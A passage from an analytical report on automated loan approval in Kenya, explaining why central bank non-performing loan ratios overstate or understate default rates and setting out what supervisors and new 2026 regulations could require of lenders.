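| Weekly | Each cohort compared with earlier ones at the same age | Head of credit risk | Three standard errors above normal | Stop limit increases and find the cause |
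| Weekly | Population stability index for the score and main features | Head of data | 0.1; 0.25 | Investigate; stop limit increases |
| Weekly | Late fees, quick reborrowing and complaints | Head of customer care | A quarter above the average of the past eight weeks | Call 100 of the borrowers affected |
| Quarterly | Calibration by score band, loan size and new or repeat borrower | A reviewer who didn't build the model | Default 2 points above prediction, with at least 2,000 loans | Correct the risk estimates or tighten the cut-off |
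| Quarterly | Wrongful refusals by group | Head of compliance | A gap larger than chance would explain | Review the model's data and cut-off |
| Quarterly | Practice stop, including the phone company | Chief risk officer | Payouts continue for more than five minutes | Fix the procedure and repeat within a week |

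## What public default figures and supervisors can show

Lenders publish little about repayment, so people who want to know whether automatic approval works in Kenya usually turn to the central bank's non-performing loan ratios. A non-performing loan ratio is the share of the outstanding loan balance that is long overdue on a given date. This ratio differs from a default rate, and many newspaper reports confuse the two.

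### The central bank's figures

In its stability report of September 2025, the Central Bank of Kenya gave these ratios for digital credit providers and banks.

| Loans | Date | Non-performing loan ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Digital credit providers, all loans | December 2024 | 16.02% |
| Digital credit providers, all loans | March 2025 | 15.9% |
| Commercial banks, all loans | December 2024 | 17.1% |
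| Commercial banks, all loans | March 2025 | 17.2% |
| Digital loans below KSh 1,000 | Not given | 83.1% |
| Digital loans of KSh 1,000 to 5,000 | Not given | 69.4% |
| Digital loans of KSh 50,001 to 100,000 | Not given | 16.4% |

The central bank describes 16.4% as the lowest ratio of any size band, yet the overall figures are 16.02% and 15.9%. An overall ratio is a weighted average of its bands, so it can't be lower than all of them. The overall and band figures must therefore differ in date, coverage or definition.

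The difference in dates probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the band figures and the overall ratio. Sacco Review's *Majority of Kenyans borrowing Ksh 1,000 or less default on loans* dates the 83.1% to June 2025, three months after the last overall figure. Even if the overall ratio had risen to 17% by then, loans below KSh 5,000 could have made up only about 1% of the balance. The band figures may cover only some lenders or count borrowers instead of money.

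The central bank concludes from the overall ratios that digital lenders vet borrowers more effectively than banks do. In The Standard's *Kenya lenders turn to AI, digital assets to reshape credit market*, Gideon Kipyakwai, who runs the credit bureau Metropol, partly credits automated scoring for digital lenders' lower ratios. But the gap in March 2025 was only 1.3 percentage points. The banks' ratio fell by more than that between August 2025 and January 2026, from 17.6% to 15.5%, according to Khusoko's *Kenya's banking sector stable as Moody's and CBK highlight resilience* (2026). Some banks also approve phone loans automatically, so the comparison doesn't show how software performs against loan officers.

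### Why "eight in ten borrowers default" doesn't follow

The figures for each loan-size band, including the 83.1% for loans under KSh 1,000, overstate how many borrowers default, because repaid loans leave the outstanding balance within weeks while unpaid ones can stay in it for years. Sacco Review misreads the 83.1% as meaning that eight in ten people who borrowed less than KSh 1,000 failed to repay. TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to verify income before issuing mobile loans* (2026) also wrongly calls the band figures default rates.

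Suppose a lender makes 100 loans of equal size each month, all for 30 days. Borrowers never repay 10 of them, and the lender counts every overdue loan as bad. At any time, it has 100 loans that aren't yet due. If it keeps bad loans on its books for 24 months, it also has 240 bad ones, and its ratio is

240 / (100 + 240) = 240 / 340 = 71%.

Over those 24 months, borrowers repaid 2,160 of the 2,400 loans that fell due, so the default rate was 10%. A newspaper that reported "seven in ten borrowers default" would have overstated the rate sevenfold.

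If the lender writes off bad loans after six months, it has 60 bad loans on its books, and the ratio falls to 60 / 160, or 38%. If it also counts a loan as bad only once it is 90 days overdue, the ratio falls to 19%. Borrowers behave the same way in all three cases.

Rapid growth also lowers the ratio, as it did for OPay in Nigeria. If the lender in the example doubled its monthly lending every year and kept bad loans for 24 months, its ratio would be 56% instead of 71%. Kenya's digital credit providers have been growing at about that pace. The ratio rises when a lender withdraws from a market. If the lender stopped making loans below KSh 1,000, borrowers would repay the good ones within a month, leaving only bad ones, and the ratio for loans of that size would reach 100%.

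The ratio also depends on the length of the loans. If the lender in the example made 12-month loans, with the whole sum due at the end, it would have 1,200 loans not yet due and 240 bad ones. The same 10% default rate would give a ratio of 17%. Banks make much longer loans than digital lenders, so the two can have similar ratios but very different default rates.

The table shows what share of 30-day loans would have to go unpaid to produce each of the central bank's ratios, assuming steady lending and counting every overdue loan as bad.

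| Time bad loans stay on the books | Default rate behind a ratio of 69.4% | Default rate behind a ratio of 83.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 82% |
| 12 months | 19% | 41% |
| 24 months | 9% | 20% |
| 36 months | 6% | 14% |

The press's interpretation would be right for the smallest loans only if lenders wrote off bad loans after about six months. If loans lasted 7 days and lenders wrote off bad ones after 24 months, a default rate of less than 5% would be enough to produce the 83.1% figure. The central bank hasn't published how long lenders keep bad loans on their books, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies.

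By the same arithmetic, the overall ratio of 16% would imply a default rate of about 2% if all the loans ran for 30 days and lenders kept bad ones on their books for a year. That seems too low, since bank managers in Nairobi told Mwesigwa and colleagues that rates were 15% to 30%. Digital credit providers may write off bad loans quickly, or larger and longer loans may make up most of their balance. In either case, the 16% ratio is a poor guide to the default risk of a KSh 2,000 loan.

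TechCabal also mentions reports of default rates as high as 40% for digital lenders overall, but does not define the term. The ratio can be well above or below the default rate, so a ratio of 16% and a default rate of 40% could both be true. According to The Rio Times, the digital lending section of the central bank's next stability report gives no default rate.

### Other reasons why small loans go unpaid

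Default on the smallest loans may really be higher than on larger ones, but poor scoring isn't the only possible cause. Kenya bars lenders from listing very small debts with credit reference bureaus. The rule followed years in which lenders blacklisted millions of people over mobile loans, many of them below KSh 500, as Mutiso recalls in his article on AI in lending (also published by the broadcaster KBC). A borrower who knows that a lender can't list her debt has less reason to repay it. If she stops paying for that reason, the lender would have lost the money even if a loan officer had approved the loan.

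The rule can't fully explain the high ratios. The central bank set the threshold at KSh 1,000 in 2020, so the rule doesn't protect most borrowers in the KSh 1,000 to 5,000 band, where the ratio is still 69.4%. The smallest loans also go mostly to first-time borrowers, who default more often, and lenders have little reason to pursue repayment. The Rio Times reports the central bank's view that recovering a small debt can cost more than the debt itself.

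A supervisor could test whether the KSh 1,000 listing threshold affects default by comparing otherwise similar borrowers who owe KSh 950 and KSh 1,050. If default dropped sharply just above the threshold, the threat of a listing would be the likely reason. The comparison would have to use loan limits that lenders had set, because people who choose to borrow slightly less may differ from those who choose to borrow slightly more.

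Another possible explanation is that scores miss changes in borrowers' behaviour after payout. The central bank says this may happen, and thinks people who borrow small amounts are especially prone to such changes. A model trained on past loans does learn how often similar people failed to repay after payout, whatever their reasons, but its predictions become wrong when those reasons change. For example, if a new rule makes it safer to ignore small debts, applicants with the same payment records as before will default more often, but the model will keep predicting the old rate until lenders retrain it.

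### What the Hustler Fund can show

The Hustler Fund, which the Kenyan government launched in November 2022, lends through a phone menu without a loan officer. Any adult with an identity card and a registered phone line could apply. First loans started at KSh 500 for 14 days, with interest of 8% a year.

On those terms, interest on KSh 500 for 14 days is about KSh 1.50, so a single default cancels the interest on more than 300 repaid loans. A private lender charging that rate could not survive even a 1% default rate. The government accepted losses to reach people whom banks turned away, so a high default rate wouldn't show that the fund's software had failed to do what the government wanted.

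Some borrowers may also treat a state loan differently from a private one, seeing it as a political gift or expecting the government to forgive it. A trader who leaves a KSh 500 state loan unpaid might still repay her M-Shwari loan on time because she needs to borrow from M-Shwari again. The fund's published balances have the same problem as the central bank's ratios, because unpaid 14-day loans accumulate while repaid ones drop out.

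To measure the effect of automation, the government would have needed officers to decide a random half of the applications, with the same terms and collection methods for all of them. Comparing the fund with Kenya's older Uwezo Fund, in which local committees consider applications, wouldn't isolate that effect, because Uwezo lends mainly to groups.

The fund's records could still help a bank test its repayment score, because the fund lent to many people whom a private lender would have refused. The bank could compute the score for these people as of the day they borrowed, then check whether those with low scores repaid less often. This would resemble a random approval sample but provide weaker evidence, because people chose to apply to the fund and may not repay a bank in the same way.

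### Licensing, inspection and penalties

A supervisor can require information that lenders don't publish. In Kenya this starts before licensing, when the Central Bank of Kenya reviews a digital credit provider's business model, its consumer protection and whether its owners and managers are fit to run it. These checks can keep out dishonest firms, but an honestly run firm can still have a model whose refusals are mostly wrong.

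The number of licensed lenders rose from 126 in July 2025 to 281 in September 2026, so the central bank has more than twice as many firms to supervise.

On 29 September 2026, the central bank published regulations meant to widen its reach. They cover all lenders that don't take deposits, including firms that finance motorcycles or let customers buy now and pay later. According to Pulse Kenya's *Parliament to CBK*, they replace the 2022 regulations and require safeguards for automated credit decisions. Firms with at least KSh 20 million in initial capital need a licence, while those with less only have to register. Newly covered lenders have until 29 March 2027 to apply.

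The regulations also change how lenders apply repayments, which must go first to principal, then to fees and charges, and last to interest. Suppose the market trader owes KSh 3,000 in principal and KSh 540 in fees, and pays KSh 3,000. If the lender applied her payment to the fees first, she would still owe KSh 540 of principal. Under the new order, she would owe KSh 540 in fees and no principal. A statistic based on unpaid principal would therefore improve without anyone repaying more, so a supervisor comparing figures from before and after the change would need to adjust for this.

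It isn't certain when the rules will apply. On 12 November 2026, a parliamentary committee told the central bank to suspend them and redraft several clauses. Pulse Kenya describes the regulations as published, whereas Kahawatungu's *MPs Order CBK to Halt Rollout of Proposed Credit Provider Regulations* calls them proposed. MPs objected to clauses that would let the central bank demand "any other document" but don't specify when it could do so. This power might help an inspector who finds an unexpected problem in a scoring system, but lenders can't prepare for a duty that the rules don't describe. The central bank could meet the objection by listing the records it expects lenders to keep.

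The committee also challenged the fines, which could reach KSh 2 million or three times the lender's gain, whichever is higher. Its chair, Samuel Chepkonga, said they exceeded the legal maximum for such regulations. The limit based on the lender's gain matters more than the fixed sum. In the earlier example of a lender making 50,000 loans a day, a rise in late payment brought in almost KSh 1.9 million in extra fees on each day's loans, so a KSh 2 million fine would cost the lender little more than one day's extra fees.

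The central bank can also revoke a lender's licence, for example if the lender fails to resolve a customer's complaint in the prescribed time and manner or imposes unjustifiable charges, according to Spencer West's *A Refresher on the Licensing and Ongoing Compliance Requirements*. Closing a large lender could hurt its customers, some of whom repay in order to borrow again. A smaller step might therefore work better, such as forbidding the lender to take on new borrowers or raise loan limits until it fixes the fault.

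Barring unlicensed lenders from suing borrowers is a less dependable sanction. In December 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that an unlicensed lender couldn't sue a borrower for the rest of a KSh 120,000 loan. Mondaq's *Rei-Iman v Succeed Capital And What It Means For Private Credit* criticises the reasoning and cites a later Court of Appeal ruling that a company doesn't lose its capacity to sue by breaking a regulation. Whether an unlicensed lender can sue hardly matters for a KSh 3,000 loan, because few lenders would go to court over that sum.

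The central bank has signalled that it will inspect banks' loan-pricing models on site from March 2027 (Mbogoh, 2026, *CBK signals on-site inspection of banks' credit pricing model from March 2027*). Inspectors could examine loan-approval models in a similar way. They could pick 300 past decisions at random, run the original data through the version of the model in use that day, and check that each result matches what the applicant was told. If all 300 matched, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all decisions failed to match. For a lender deciding on 50,000 applications a day, that could still mean up to 500 faulty decisions daily. The test would detect software that failed to follow its own rules, but it would not show whether those rules refused the wrong people.

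Under a separate draft consumer protection framework described by TechCabal, lenders would have to use reliable information on income, expenses and debts to make a reasonable assessment that the borrower can repay "without financial hardship". The Central Bank of Kenya asked for responses by 28 April 2026 in its *Invitation for Comments from Public on Draft Financial Consumer Protection Framework*. If the requirement becomes law, a high repayment score alone may not be enough to approve a loan.

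### The survey on artificial intelligence

In July 2025, the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) announced the results of a survey on artificial intelligence (AI) among the institutions it supervises. Respondents included commercial banks, microfinance banks and digital credit providers. Business Daily's *Credit risk assessment tops AI use by Kenyan lenders* reports that half of the respondents had adopted AI, and that 65% of these adopters, or about a third of all respondents, used it to score credit risk.

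TechTrendsKE's *How AI Credit Risk Scoring in Kenya Is Changing Who Gets Loans* puts the use of AI in credit scoring at 80% for digital credit providers, 75% for microfinance banks and 45% for commercial banks. These must be shares of the institutions that use AI, because the overall figure of a third would be impossible if at least 45% of all institutions in each group used it for credit scoring.

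The survey doesn't measure how many loans software approves. A lender with a simple scorecard may have answered that it doesn't use AI, even if no employee reads the applications. Another may use machine learning only to advise loan officers, who make every decision. The survey also counts each lender once, regardless of how many loans it makes. To measure automation, the central bank would have to ask lenders what share of applications a person decided.

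The answers suggest that many lenders have little experience with these systems. Business Daily's *Most Kenyan banks AI-immature despite adoption, survey shows* reported that 67% of institutions were still at an early stage, either only aware of AI or running small pilots. In Business Today's *CBK sets new tone for responsible AI*, a representative said that 93% wanted formal guidance from the central bank. The article also reported that the central bank was finalising a guidance note.

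More than a year after the survey, there was no sign that the Central Bank of Kenya had issued the note on AI. Its list of circulars in early September 2026 included no such note, and later that month Mutiso was still asking for rules within twelve months. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, a different regulator, published its own guidance in July.

Still, the central bank's position is becoming clearer. Its governor, Kamau Thugge, said in July 2026 that responsibility for credit decisions must rest "with banks and not algorithms" (Muriuki, 2026, *Banks urged to move beyond collateral as AI reshapes lending*). A headline in The Standard, *Banks must seek approval before using AI to reject or approve loans*, goes further and attributes that demand to the central bank. Advance approval would let the central bank stop a badly tested model before anyone borrowed. But lenders often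 change models, data and cut-offs, so the rule would have to define which changes need a new approval.

If Parliament passes Kenya's 2026 Artificial Intelligence Bill, it would add another regulator, an independent AI commissioner, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). RegTech Africa's *Kenya Moves to Regulate High-Risk AI with Fines and Jail Terms* reports that operating a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, without authorisation could lead to a fine of KSh 5 million or three years in prison.

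### Lenders' influence on the rules

Regulators often depend on the industry they supervise for information. For its AI survey, Kenya's central bank asked lenders about the scoring systems they use, but it did not include refused applicants. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries also seek out regulation and shape it to their own benefit, for example by keeping out competitors.

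Mutiso's proposals show what the industry wants, and some would make supervision easier. He says lenders should demand that any firm selling them a scoring system provide a description of the system's training data, error rates for each group of customers, evidence of tests for bias, and a log of decisions that an outsider can read. He also wants each lender to keep a register of its models, with a named owner for each model who reports to the board.

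Mutiso wants the strictest rules to apply only to opaque and autonomous systems, so a "mature explainable scorecard" would be exempt. A simple scorecard is easier to inspect, but it can refuse as many good borrowers as a complex model. Several Nairobi teams use logistic regression, so the exemption might cover a large part of the market. A rule based on how many people a system affects and how much its errors harm them would avoid this gap.

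He also wants the central bank to be the lead regulator, so that no lender answers to five agencies for one model. This could spare lenders contradictory demands, and the central bank understands credit better than a general AI office would. However, its stability report deals mainly with whether lenders are repaid. A data protection regulator has more reason to ask about people who were refused because of wrong data.

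The European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mutiso incorrectly writes that the credit-scoring requirements came into force on 2 August 2026.

### The data a supervisor would need

A supervisor that wanted to judge automatic approval by its results could require the following from each lender every month.

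| Data | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Loans by week of payout, size, length and new or repeat borrower, with the share unpaid 7, 30 and 90 days after the due date | How many loans default, and is the rate rising? |
| Overdue balance by age, and loans written off or sold | How much do growth and write-offs affect the non-performing loan ratio? |
| Late fees, and loans taken within a day of repaying the last one | Does the lender profit from borrowers in difficulty? |
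| Applications, refusals and main reasons, by gender and county | Whom does the lender turn away? |
| Repayment in a random approval sample | How many refusals are wrong? |
| Share of applications a person decided, and appeals reversed | How automatic is approval, and can people get mistakes corrected? |
| Dated log of changes to the model, its data, the cut-off and the limits | Which change came before a rise in default or refusals? |
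| Confirmed frauds, duplicate payouts and wrong deductions, with refunds | Do faults outside the model harm borrowers? |
| A coded identity number for each borrower | Do the same people owe several lenders? |

Only the supervisor could find out, for the whole market, how many people are overdue with several lenders at once. Suppose three lenders each have 1,000 borrowers, and each reports that 100 of them are 30 days overdue. These could be 300 people with one overdue loan each, or 100 people with three each, who would be in much deeper trouble. The lenders' separate reports would be identical in both cases. The supervisor could tell the two cases apart by matching borrowers' coded numbers across lenders, without seeing anyone's name, provided that all lenders create the codes in the same way.

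Small lenders couldn't supply everything in the table. A firm that makes 500 loans a month would need years to learn much from its own random approval sample. The central bank could let such firms pool their samples, or it could require samples only from firms that make more than a certain number of loans and accept knowing less about the smallest ones.

The central bank should also publish part of the data, using the same definition of default for every lender. A lender could lower its default rate by refusing more people, including many who would have repaid, so the central bank should publish each lender's refusal rate beside its default rate, with separate figures for first-time borrowers.
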